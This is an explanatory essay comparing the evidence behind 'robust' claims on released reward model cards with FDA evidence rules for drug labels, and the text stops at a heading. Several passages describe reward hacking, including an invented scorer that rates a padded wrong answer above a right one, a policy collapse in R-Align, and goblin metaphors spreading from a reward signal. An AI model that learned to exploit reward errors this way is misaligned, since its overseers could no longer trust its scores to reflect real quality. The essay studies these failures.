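# What evidence should back robustness claims in released reward model documentation

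## What a reward model is and what "robust" can mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to prompts, and better responses should get higher scores. Developers of large language models, which generate text in chatbots and similar products, use reward models to train other models and to select or filter their responses. Building a reward model requires many judgements about which responses are better, so teams often download one that another developer has released. They depend on its documentation to learn when they can trust the scores.

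Developers who call a released reward model "robust" are claiming that its judgements stay reliable under some change or pressure. This robustness claim sounds strong but commits them to very little. Drug makers in the United States face a stricter rule, because the law requires substantial evidence for the effect claimed on a drug's label. To use that rule as a comparison when asking what evidence a robustness claim should have, we first need to establish what a reward model does and what the claim could mean.

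### From preference pairs to scores

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with one labeled as better by a person or sometimes by a language model or an automatic check. To build the reward model, the developer takes an existing language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, the score r (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*).

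Training ties these scores to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability that A wins is 1/1.22, or about 82%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled winner. If the human label favours A, the penalty is 0.20 and training changes little. If the label favours B, the probability is 18%, the penalty is 1.70, and training raises B's score relative to A's. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used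 51,200 labelled pairs for this kind of training in one experiment.

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves it at 82%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues advise reading scores mainly as relative rankings unless someone has checked their absolute scale. The usual test, pairwise accuracy, is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. It measures only the direction of the gap, not its size.

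### Types and uses

The model described so far is a scalar (or discriminative) reward model, which takes in text and outputs one number without reasons. A generative reward model first writes a critique in ordinary language, and software then extracts a score or a verdict from it. It runs more slowly, but a person can inspect its reasons. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, which helps to locate the first mistake in a calculation but usually requires labels for the individual steps. Process reward models can be scalar or generative.

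Reward models have three main uses. In reinforcement learning, a policy model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the policy model writes N responses to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy model. In data filtering, developers score a set of examples and keep the best for training a later model. These uses differ in how strongly they select for errors in the scores. Best-of-4 can exploit an error only if one of four ordinary responses happens to trigger it, while reinforcement learning repeats the search many times and changes the policy model as it goes.

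### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers use "robust" for at least three properties, and a good result on one leaves the others open.

A reward model is robust to rewording if its judgements hold when the wording or layout changes but the meaning does not. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) defines this in terms of ranking. If both responses in a pair undergo the same harmless change, the better one should still score higher. In one example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The order should hold if the prompt instead asks for two species that inhabit the sea and both responses are reworded to match. Leading reward models often fail such tests. On mathematical problems, changing only the format of the final answer could cut accuracy from above 95%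 to 73%.

Hong and colleagues use "robustness" to mean accuracy on new kinds of input. They trained reward models on responses from 17 language models, then tested them on four sets that combined familiar or unfamiliar prompts with responses from those 17 models or from four others. Testing this kind of robustness requires new labels, because the response pairs are not altered versions of pairs whose correct ranking is already known. A reward model can lose accuracy on only some kinds of new input. Liu and colleagues cite a process reward model for mathematics that carried over to physics and chemistry but lost accuracy in psychology and history.

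It is not always clear whether a changed prompt is a rewording or a new kind of input. Liu and colleagues count a translated prompt as a new kind of question, and cite a reward model whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% after translation. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) groups a change of language with typos and formatting, as noise that a good reward model should withstand. Because either grouping is defensible, developers have reason to name the change they tested.

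Robustness under optimisation means that a higher score still indicates a better response after developers have trained a policy model to raise the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the failure of this property, called over-optimisation, in which further optimisation against the reward model lowers true quality past some point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation in much the same way. Hong and colleagues use the term for poor accuracy on unseen inputs, so it too needs a definition wherever it appears.

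Optimising a policy model with reinforcement learning in effect selects for the reward model's mistakes, because responses that the reward model overrates earn high scores and the policy model comes to produce more of them. Ordinary new inputs, such as history questions collected by a tester, are not selected this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, explains that good predictions on the distribution of prompts and responses used in training do not guarantee good predictions on the different distribution of responses that an optimised policy model generates.

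A reward model can pass one test and fail another. For example, a flawed reward model scoring answers to "What is 17 × 6?" might add 0.5 to the score for every sentence of reassurance, such as "I have checked this twice".

| Response | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Right answer, 102 | 3.0 |
| Right answer, reworded | 2.9 |
| Wrong answer, 112 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, reworded | 1.1 |
| Wrong answer, 112, with five sentences of reassurance | 3.5 |

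The right answer scores higher with or without rewording. Questions from new subjects may not reduce accuracy either, as long as both responses in each test pair contain about the same amount of reassurance. But reinforcement learning against this reward model rewards the policy model for reassurance whether or not the answer is right, and the padded wrong answer already scores higher than the plain right one. Conversely, a reward model that scores misspelled text inaccurately fails the rewording test but may do well with a policy model that never misspells anything.

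Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a real example of this in *R-Align*. They compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). They then used each to train the same policy model. The reward model's score rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

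The written critiques suggest an explanation. A generative reward model can pick the right response for the wrong reason. For example, if it prefers a reply to an upset user for its bullet points rather than its sympathy, a policy model can learn to produce bullet points. Of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 59% came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro both compiled the reference explanations and graded the matches, so these percentages depend on a single language model. In later runs, reward models trained to give matching reasons produced better policy models, which supports the explanation.

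The intended use matters as well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ran 113 reward models through their benchmark and had each choose the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks. Benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87. They also tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where benchmark scores were only a rough guide to performance, mostly among the weaker models. Reward models with top scores often failed to improve the policy model when the two came from different base models. They conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for strong reinforcement learning performance. A developer could thus have sound evidence for recommending a reward model for best-of-16 selection but none for recommending it as a training signal.

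### Model cards and what users cannot see

Users look for such distinctions in the model card, the document that developers publish with a model to state its uses, tests and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the format in response to commercial systems, including face recognition, whose errors came to light only after they had harmed people. The paper proposes a one- to two-page record with nine sections, including intended use, metrics, evaluation data and caveats, and gives sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic comment detector.

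Much of the idea came from older industries. The entry for out-of-scope uses is based on warning labels on food and toys and disclaimers in datasheets for electronic parts. One suggested warning is that the model is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mitchell and colleagues also pointed to medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration decided in 1998 that drug trials must report results by age, race and gender.

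A reward model's scores are mostly used to train another model, which can pick up the reward model's mistakes. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) traced this in a controlled experiment in *From Constitutions to Control*. They flipped an increasing share of preference labels on job recommendations toward gender stereotypes, trained standard reward models on the altered labels, and used each reward model to select training responses for a policy model. The more labels they flipped, the more often the policy model recommended stereotyped jobs. Its film recommendations also shifted along gender lines, although the selected training responses concerned only jobs.

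*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by OpenAI's models to a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality option. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The option accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the metaphors spread to responses without it, and many examples appeared in the training data of a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not describe the signal as a released reward model. Even with access to the signal, the data and the training records, OpenAI took months to find the cause, and a team that downloads a reward model may have only the scores and the model card.

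Picking a highly ranked reward model does not remove the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. All five favoured a blunt wrong answer over the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hesitant one. Training on such scores rewards a policy model for sounding certain. Other biases, which no single score would reveal, come from the language model on which the developer built the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models, and still finds them after controlling for the source and amount of preference data.

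*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some of a reward model's wrong rankings are harmless to reinforcement learning or even help it, and that accuracy is flawed because it counts all errors alike. Measures that weight errors by harm usually correlate better with the trained model's performance, though sometimes still weakly. A user who knows only the error rate cannot tell harmless errors from harmful ones, so a useful model card has to describe the errors as well as give their rate.

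### The example release

Suppose a developer publishes a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The model card lists reinforcement learning, best-of-N sampling and data filtering as intended uses, but its only description of the model's reliability is the word "robust".

One team downloads the example release to filter forum posts full of typos. Another wants to rank answers to legal questions, a subject that may or may not have appeared in the preference pairs. A startup plans to train a policy model against the reward model for weeks. Each could take "robust" to cover its own use, but the developer may have tested for only one of these uses, or for none. If the reward model did very well on a paraphrase test, the developer could sincerely call it robust, and the startup could still end up with a policy model that adds five sentences of reassurance to every wrong answer.

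## What evidence a claim on a drug label needs

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug's label, the prescribing information that tells doctors what the drug treats, what dose to give and what the risks are. No regulator has to approve the example release's model card. Reward models differ from drugs in ways that limit the comparison, but the drug rules show how much work can go into supporting one sentence of documentation.

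One example is the claim that vilazodone, an antidepressant sold as Viibryd, treats major depressive disorder. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 205 patients to 40 mg of vilazodone and 204 to a placebo. The FDA judged the trial positive and approved the drug in January 2011, according to agency records examined in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022).

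### The legal test

Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The definition mostly concerns the kind of evidence and whom it must convince, rather than the quantity. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and it must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions of use in the labelling. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, quotes this definition and calls such evidence necessary but not sufficient. The agency must also find that the drug is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

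The evidence has to match the conditions of use on the label. For vilazodone, it had to show only that the drug relieves depression in the kind of patient and at the doses listed. A new disease, age group or dose requires a new claim, which companies can sometimes support with existing evidence. For example, adult trials can support use in children if other evidence shows that the disease, the body's handling of the drug and the response to treatment are similar in both groups. The company has to convince the FDA that the existing evidence applies.

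### What makes a study adequate and well controlled

Many depressed patients get better without treatment. Others improve because they expect a pill to help, and a hopeful doctor may see improvement that is not there. *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 314.126), lists the features that let a study separate a drug's effect from these influences.

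The study needs a control, a comparison that shows what would have happened without the drug. Vilazodone's control was a placebo, but researchers can also compare a drug with another dose, with no treatment or with an existing drug. The rule usually allows comparison with past patients only in special circumstances, such as studies of diseases with high and predictable mortality, or of general anaesthetics, whose effect is obvious.

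Researchers must then assign patients to the groups, usually at random, so that the groups are comparable. If doctors chose who received vilazodone, they might give it to the milder cases, and those patients would do better even if the drug had no effect.

Blinding keeps patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. It can fail during a trial even if the design was sound. In the FDA's example, a drug's effects reveal who is taking it, and the trial measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. Patients who know they have the real drug may try harder, so the result may no longer count towards substantial evidence.

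The rule also calls for a well-defined and reliable way to measure the response. The measure that decides the trial is called its primary endpoint, and in depression trials it is usually a score on a symptom scale. Finally, the study plan should describe the analysis in advance. A researcher with ten outcomes and several ways of handling patients who drop out can often find some combination that favours the drug. Fixing one combination beforehand prevents this.

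Companies commonly test at a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which means that if the drug did nothing, at most 2.5% of trials would pass by chance. The FDA must also judge the effect clinically meaningful, because a very large trial can detect an improvement too small for any patient to notice.

Studies without a proper control can support a well-controlled one, but they cannot be the sole basis for approving a claim of effectiveness. The FDA does not consider isolated case reports for this purpose.

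### One trial or two

The statute uses the plural "investigations," and the FDA long expected two adequate and well-controlled trials by default. Vilazodone, for example, had two positive trials, the second of which compared 235 patients on 40 mg with 233 on placebo.

The statute also lets the FDA accept one such trial together with "confirmatory evidence". The draft guidance of June 2026 focuses on this option. In *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter interprets the draft as making this option the new default and thinks the FDA may now have to justify any demand for a second trial. The draft does not change the statute or the rule on study design.

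The strength of the confirmatory evidence needed depends on the trial. This evidence would generally come from other well-controlled trials, either of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs that work in the same way. A company without such evidence needs a "highly persuasive" trial. The FDA expects that trial to cover a broad population at several sites, to use an endpoint such as death or irreversible harm, and to have little missing data. Its results should be consistent across secondary endpoints and important subgroups. Early-phase studies may then be enough confirmation. The agency may still recommend a second trial, for instance if the first left out older patients who are likely to take the drug.

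The draft also warns that one trial at the usual significance level may not be enough when there was little reason to expect the drug to work. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 10 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. One trial of each drug yields 9 true positives and about 2.25 false positives (90 × 0.025), so 20% of the positive results are wrong. If 50 of the drugs work, only 2.7% of the positive results are wrong. If only 10 work but each drug needs two positive trials, the share of wrong results falls from 20% to 0.7%.

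That last figure assumes that the two trials' errors are independent. Two trials with the same design can share a flaw, in which case the second adds less evidence than the figure implies. For this reason, the FDA notes that two different trials may be more convincing than an exact repetition. Its example is testing a diabetes drug once in patients who rely on diet and exercise and once in patients who already take two or three other drugs.

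The chance that an ineffective drug passes two trials also depends on how many trials were run. The FDA's records contain seven trials of vilazodone, five of which the agency judged negative. A drug with no effect would pass two trials out of two only 0.06% of the time, but it would pass at least two out of seven about 1.2% of the time, roughly 19 times as often. The negative trials don't prove that vilazodone is useless, because three of the five tested nothing above 20 mg, and the dose may explain part of the difference. But a reader who knows only of the two successes wouldn't know to ask why the other trials were negative. The 2026 draft states that all relevant trials count, and that a trial that rules out a meaningful effect can undermine positive ones unless there is a clear and compelling explanation.

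Drug approvals had moved towards single trials well before the draft. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. Kaplan grants that this may bring treatments to patients sooner but worries about the strength of the evidence.

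Comments on the draft were due by 22 September 2026. In late August the FDA still listed it as "not for implementation", and no final version seems to have followed by early December. Once final, the draft will replace guidance from 1998.

### Surrogate endpoints

The FDA prefers clinical endpoints, which describe how a patient feels, functions or survives, but these can take years to measure. A surrogate endpoint is a stand-in that companies can often measure earlier or more precisely, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. It has no value to the patient in itself and is useful only if a drug's effect on it predicts an effect on the clinical endpoint.

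What the FDA will accept depends on how well researchers have established the link between a surrogate and clinical benefit. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, a faster route with its own criteria. That route still requires substantial evidence, and the label must describe any uncertainty about the expected benefit.

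A drug can improve a plausible surrogate and still harm patients. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found in 1989 that two of these drugs raised the death rate. Both drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so a study that measured only this surrogate would have counted them as a success. The mistake was to assume that because irregular beats predicted death, suppressing them would prevent it. The FDA therefore asks for evidence that connects a drug's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the clinical outcome.

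### Non-inferiority trials and their margin

When a placebo would be unethical because a good treatment already exists, a company can run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than the existing one. The company must state in advance how much worse is acceptable, a limit called the margin. Testers can also set a margin for a reward model's loss of accuracy.

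Suppose an existing antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and earlier placebo trials suggest that 50% would recover untreated. Its effect is then 30 percentage points. A company decides that its new drug can be at most 10 points worse, and finds that it cures 78%. The observed 2-point difference could be smaller than the true one by chance, so the company has to look at the whole range of differences compatible with the data.

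| Patients per group (invented) | Cure rates, new and existing drug | 95% confidence interval for the difference | Result with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% and 80% | 7 points worse to 3 points better | Passes |
| 125 | 78% and 80% | 12 points worse to 8 points better | Fails |

The smaller trial fails even though the cure rates are identical, because it cannot rule out a loss of more than 10 points. The burden of proof is therefore on the company. In an ordinary comparison, a trial may find "no significant difference" only because it was too small to detect one. The margin must also be well below the existing drug's effect. With a margin of 40 points, a drug that did nothing could pass, since it would be only about 30 points worse than the existing drug.

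Even a sensible margin depends on the existing drug having worked as usual, which the trial does not test. If most of the patients had viral infections, neither antibiotic would help, the two groups would recover at the same rate, and the new drug would look non-inferior. The rule on study design therefore requires the analysis to explain why both drugs should count as effective, for example by citing earlier placebo-controlled trials.

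Some trials compare a new drug with an existing one and have no placebo group. The FDA considers this design credible when the existing drug has shown a large, consistent effect in similar patients. Antidepressants lack that consistency. About half of the placebo-controlled trials of approved antidepressants were not positive, so showing that a new antidepressant matches an old one would prove little without a placebo group.

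### Benefit claims and warnings

Once the FDA has accepted the evidence, the label's wording must still meet the general requirements for prescription drugs in the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 201.56, *Requirements on content and format of labeling*). In the text current to June 2026, the label must be accurate and must not be misleading or promotional in tone. It may not imply or suggest a use that lacks substantial evidence. The company must also update the label when new information makes it inaccurate or misleading.

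The detailed requirements, in 21 CFR 201.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), set different thresholds for different statements.

| Statement on the label | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The drug treats a condition | Substantial evidence of effectiveness |
| The drug works better or is safer than another for the same condition | Substantial evidence |
| The drug carries a clinically significant hazard | Reasonable evidence of a causal association |
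| The drug has a particular adverse reaction | Some basis to believe that the drug causes it |

A favorable claim on a drug label needs much stronger evidence than a warning, even when both concern the same side effect. A company can list headaches as an adverse reaction on fairly modest evidence, but it generally needs adequate and well-controlled studies to claim that its drug causes fewer headaches than a rival. The company must add a warning about a serious hazard as soon as reasonable evidence links it to the drug, even if the cause has not been definitely established.

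The threshold is lower because trials can easily miss rare side effects. If a side effect strikes 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Waiting for a controlled trial to confirm the side effect would leave patients exposed for years, perhaps indefinitely. But a false warning can scare patients away from a useful drug, and the rules do not allow every suspicion onto the label. The contraindications section, which covers situations where nobody should use the drug, must list only known hazards, not theoretical ones.

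"Reasonable evidence" is a loose phrase. According to definitions published by INHN, a network for the history of neuropsychopharmacology, no regulator is known to have defined or quantified it. The threshold caused a dispute when the FDA (2008) revised its rule on when companies can add or strengthen a warning before the agency has reviewed the change. They can do so only if newly acquired information provides sufficient evidence of a causal association. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings*, objected that companies would use this standard to delay warnings. It also saw no reason why a company should need as much evidence to be allowed to add a warning as to be required to add one. That seems right, because a company that wants to warn early has little to gain from exaggerating the danger.

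The label also has to state some gaps in the evidence, which lets a doctor tell tested uses from untested ones without reading the trials. If no group of children meets the requirements, the label must normally include the sentence "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." If trials included too few people over 65 to tell whether they respond differently, the label must say so. If the evidence supports the drug only in a subgroup, such as patients with mild disease, that limitation belongs in the section on what the drug is for.

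### What FDA review adds

A company could meet all these standards by itself and publish the results in a journal. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured how far journals' accounts of drug trials differ from the FDA's. Before a trial meant to support an application, the company registers it with the agency and files a plan that fixes how it will measure and analyze the results. Afterwards it must report the results obtained by those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyze themselves. The agency therefore knows about trials that went badly and can tell if a company has changed the endpoint.

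Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, which tested 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 in 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article matching each trial and wrote to the drug companies when they found none. For each published trial, they checked whether the result the article highlighted agreed with the FDA's verdict.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
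|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's verdict, the planned primary result was not significant. Nine of them omitted that result, and two played it down and emphasised a more favourable one.

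The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the spread of results among patients. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. If results follow a bell curve, the average patient on the drug does better than 62% of placebo patients by the FDA's figure and 66% by the journals'. The effect was real but exaggerated in the journals. The study could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had turned them down, but the distortion is the same for someone choosing a drug.

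The 2022 follow-up covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, with 13,747 patients. Journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, but only 7 of the other 15 (47%). That was still a clear improvement on the older drugs, for which the share was 11% (4 of 37 trials, where the first paper had counted 3 of 36). The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and was practically nil for the two newest drugs. Turner and colleagues think that new rules on registering trials and reporting results played a major part, although growing attention to the problem may also have helped.

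Changing the analysis can make negative trials appear positive. The FDA judged two trials of desvenlafaxine, another of the four drugs, to be negative. A journal article pooled them, used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the planned results and found an effect of 0.10, which chance could easily explain.

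Journals published the two positive trials of vilazodone, with 877 patients, but none of the five negative ones, with about 2,050. Vilazodone's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data, the widest gap among the four drugs. The gap nearly disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. Journal readers may therefore have seen a fair estimate of the approved dose's effect without learning how often the drug had failed at other doses.

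### Where the system is weak

Companies that hope to sell the drugs run most of the trials the FDA examines. A company picks the doses, the comparison and the endpoint, and the agency can object but usually does not collect its own data. Reanalysing the raw data will reveal a switched endpoint but will not make up for a narrow choice of patients. Kaplan found that industry's share of the studies behind new drugs rose after 2016, while the number supported by the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research, fell. The law also requires companies and other sponsors to post trial results publicly within one year, but the average delay was longer. Turner and colleagues put the uncollected fines for such violations at over $5 billion.

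The label also contains much less than the FDA knows. Its clinical studies section ordinarily describes the trials that support the approved use, and the rules forbid an exhaustive list of trials. A label can therefore describe two successful trials and leave out five that failed. The FDA publishes many of its reviews, which Turner and colleagues used for their work, but few doctors are likely to read a statistical review before prescribing a drug.

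The FDA may also relax the standard for life-threatening diseases without a good treatment, accepting a looser significance level, a comparison with past patients or weaker confirmatory evidence. A patient with no alternative may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug to a long wait. As a result, two drugs can both have "substantial evidence" behind their labels even if the benefit of one is much less certain.

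Doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for uses that are not on its label. The FDA can require a warning if such a use is common and carries a significant risk. If the evidence shows that the drug does not work for a common use, the agency can require the label to say that evidence of effectiveness is lacking. Often neither condition applies. If a doctor prescribes vilazodone for something other than depression, the label may not mention that use, and the FDA has not found that the drug works for it.

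## What reward model cards disclose, measured against drug labels

Developers of reward models decide for themselves what to put on a model card. Six cards published between late 2024 and June 2026 show some of what they choose to include. The sample is small and four of the six come from NVIDIA, so it can't show how common any practice is. The developers are large and well known, so their cards are probably better than average.

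Two of the cards describe scalar reward models with 8 billion parameters. One covers Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Skywork, a Chinese developer, recommends as the default choice from a series of eight. The other, *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*, covers a model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released with its RewardBench 2 benchmark.

The chip maker NVIDIA also publishes language models and the reward models it trains them with. Its card *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* (2024) describes a scalar model. Three newer NVIDIA cards describe generative models: *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025), *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603* (2026) and the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM (2026).

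| | Skywork 8B | Ai2 8B | NVIDIA 70B | NVIDIA 32B | NVIDIA 235B | NVIDIA 550B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | V2, undated (paper: July 2025) | Undated (paper: June 2025) | v1.0, Nov 2024 | v1.0, Oct 2025 | v1.0, Mar 2026 | June 2026 |
| Intended use | "Most use cases" | Research and education | Developing language models | Scoring against a stated principle | Judging responses, training a named model | Judging responses, training a named model |
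| Excluded uses or input limits | Long texts, system prompts, one variant in production | None | Long texts, perhaps languages other than English | Trained only up to 8K tokens | Maximum input only | Maximum input and list of languages |
| Test conditions | Seven named benchmarks | One named benchmark, 18 training runs | None | Two named benchmarks, with date and size | None | Benchmarks not named |
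| Uncertainty | No | No, but repeated runs | No | No | No | No |
| Tests under changed inputs | One benchmark, total only | No | No | One benchmark, by difficulty | No | No |
| Tests under optimisation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Known failures | No | Generic warning | Generic warning | No | No | No |
| Outside check | No | No | "Verified", verifier not named | No | No | No |

A "no" in the table means that the card doesn't report the test, though the developer may have run it. Papers often contain results that the card omits, and the three newer NVIDIA cards link to separate sheets on bias, safety and similar matters. But a drug company can't leave a limit off the label just because a journal article mentions it.

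### Limits that help users

Skywork's documentation is strongest on the limits that matter in everyday use. It tells users to keep conversations within 16,384 tokens, the longest length used in training, and to leave out system prompts, the standing instructions that developers often place before a conversation. It also lists the scores its sample code should produce, 23.0 for a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and about 3.6 for a wrong one. A user who gets very different numbers has probably installed something incorrectly.

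Skywork also advises using its highest-scoring model only for research or other non-production purposes. It trained this experimental variant on all 40 million of its preference pairs, with the labels of about a third flipped. The variant beats the recommended model on all seven benchmarks, with an average of 88.6 against 85.8, so a user who looked only at the scores would pick the wrong model. The warning helps such a user, but the card doesn't explain what might go wrong, which a drug label would have to do for a comparable restriction.

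A reward model can accept inputs much longer than any it was trained on. NVIDIA reports that its 32B model accepts up to 128,000 tokens but was trained only on conversations of up to 8,000. A team with 50,000-token transcripts can therefore see that its inputs are much longer than those the model was trained on. The March 2026 and June 2026 cards give only the maximum input, 128,000 and 1 million tokens respectively.

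NVIDIA warns on its card for *Qwen-3-Nemotron-32B-Reward* (2025) that a higher score shows better performance within one conversation but "does not translate across unrelated prompts". A team that filters data by keeping every response scoring above 5.0 may therefore be selecting easy prompts rather than good responses.

Ai2's card has almost no text about limits, but it gives the results of all 18 training runs on this base model, including the worst, which is a rarer disclosure. Three runs used the same listed data and settings, and scored 72.8, 71.9 and 71.7 on RewardBench 2. Another three, trained on a different dataset with identical settings, scored 69.4, 67.5 and 65.7. Chance differences in training can therefore change the score by almost 4 points.

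Ai2 made the 72.8 run the main version and says it picked the best. Because it chose that run using the same benchmark it reports, 72.8 probably reflects a little luck, and someone who repeated the recipe should expect a slightly lower score. Readers can work this out only because Ai2 published the other runs. Doctors who read the journals couldn't make a similar adjustment for vilazodone, because all five of its negative trials were missing.

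### Scores without error bars

None of the six cards gives a margin of error, though one is often easy to calculate. NVIDIA reports that its 32B model scored 81.4% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 difficult response pairs. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 77% to 85%. The coding score is 90.5%, but JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so the model got 38 right and the interval runs from about 78% to 96%. A 5-point difference between two reward models on the coding pairs would be very weak evidence that one is better.

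Error bars of this kind cover only chance variation in which pairs ended up in the benchmark. The test's set-up can matter more. On its card, Skywork gives the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 a score of 72.1 on the benchmark RM-Bench, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the paper about the same series, gives it 64.7. Another developer's model has a higher score in the paper (72.1) than on the card (68.3), so the difference doesn't look like an attempt to make the new models look better. Because the card does not describe how Skywork ran RM-Bench, a reader can't tell which figure to believe.

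A reward model's score also depends on the benchmark. Skywork's recommended model scores 96.4 on the first RewardBench, 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and 77.3 on a set of real human preferences. Malik and colleagues report that models generally score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. A model card could therefore accurately report accuracy "above 95%" for a model that gets nearly a quarter of another benchmark wrong. Skywork deserves credit for publishing all seven results, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues themselves advise against judging a reward model on a single benchmark.

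Of the benchmarks on these cards, RM-Bench comes closest to testing robustness. It includes versions of the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. In its "hard" comparisons, the worse answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that rewards formatting will tend to pick it. In December 2025, NVIDIA published results for the predecessor of its March 2026 model in *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM* (2025).

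| RM-Bench result | NVIDIA 32B, October 2025 | NVIDIA 235B, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9 | 94.0 |
| Normal | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| Hard | 83.4 | 77.4 |
| Overall | 86.2 | 87.3 |

The larger model has the better overall score, but it loses 16.6 points between the easy and hard comparisons, three times as many as the smaller model. The 32B model is the better choice for a user worried about style. Skywork reports only the overall score, so readers can't see this difference.

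The two newest cards have no such results. When NVIDIA replaced the 235B model in March 2026, it left the RM-Bench and JudgeBench scores off the new card and told users to do additional testing with data from their own use cases. The June 2026 card, as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, describes the test data as a mix of "high-quality standard benchmarks" but names none and gives no scores. NVIDIA states that it used the model to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, its large language model. This real use under optimisation is some evidence, much like a long record of prescribing for a drug. But without a comparison, nobody can tell how much the reward model contributed or whether training went wrong at some point.

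### Warnings copied from other models

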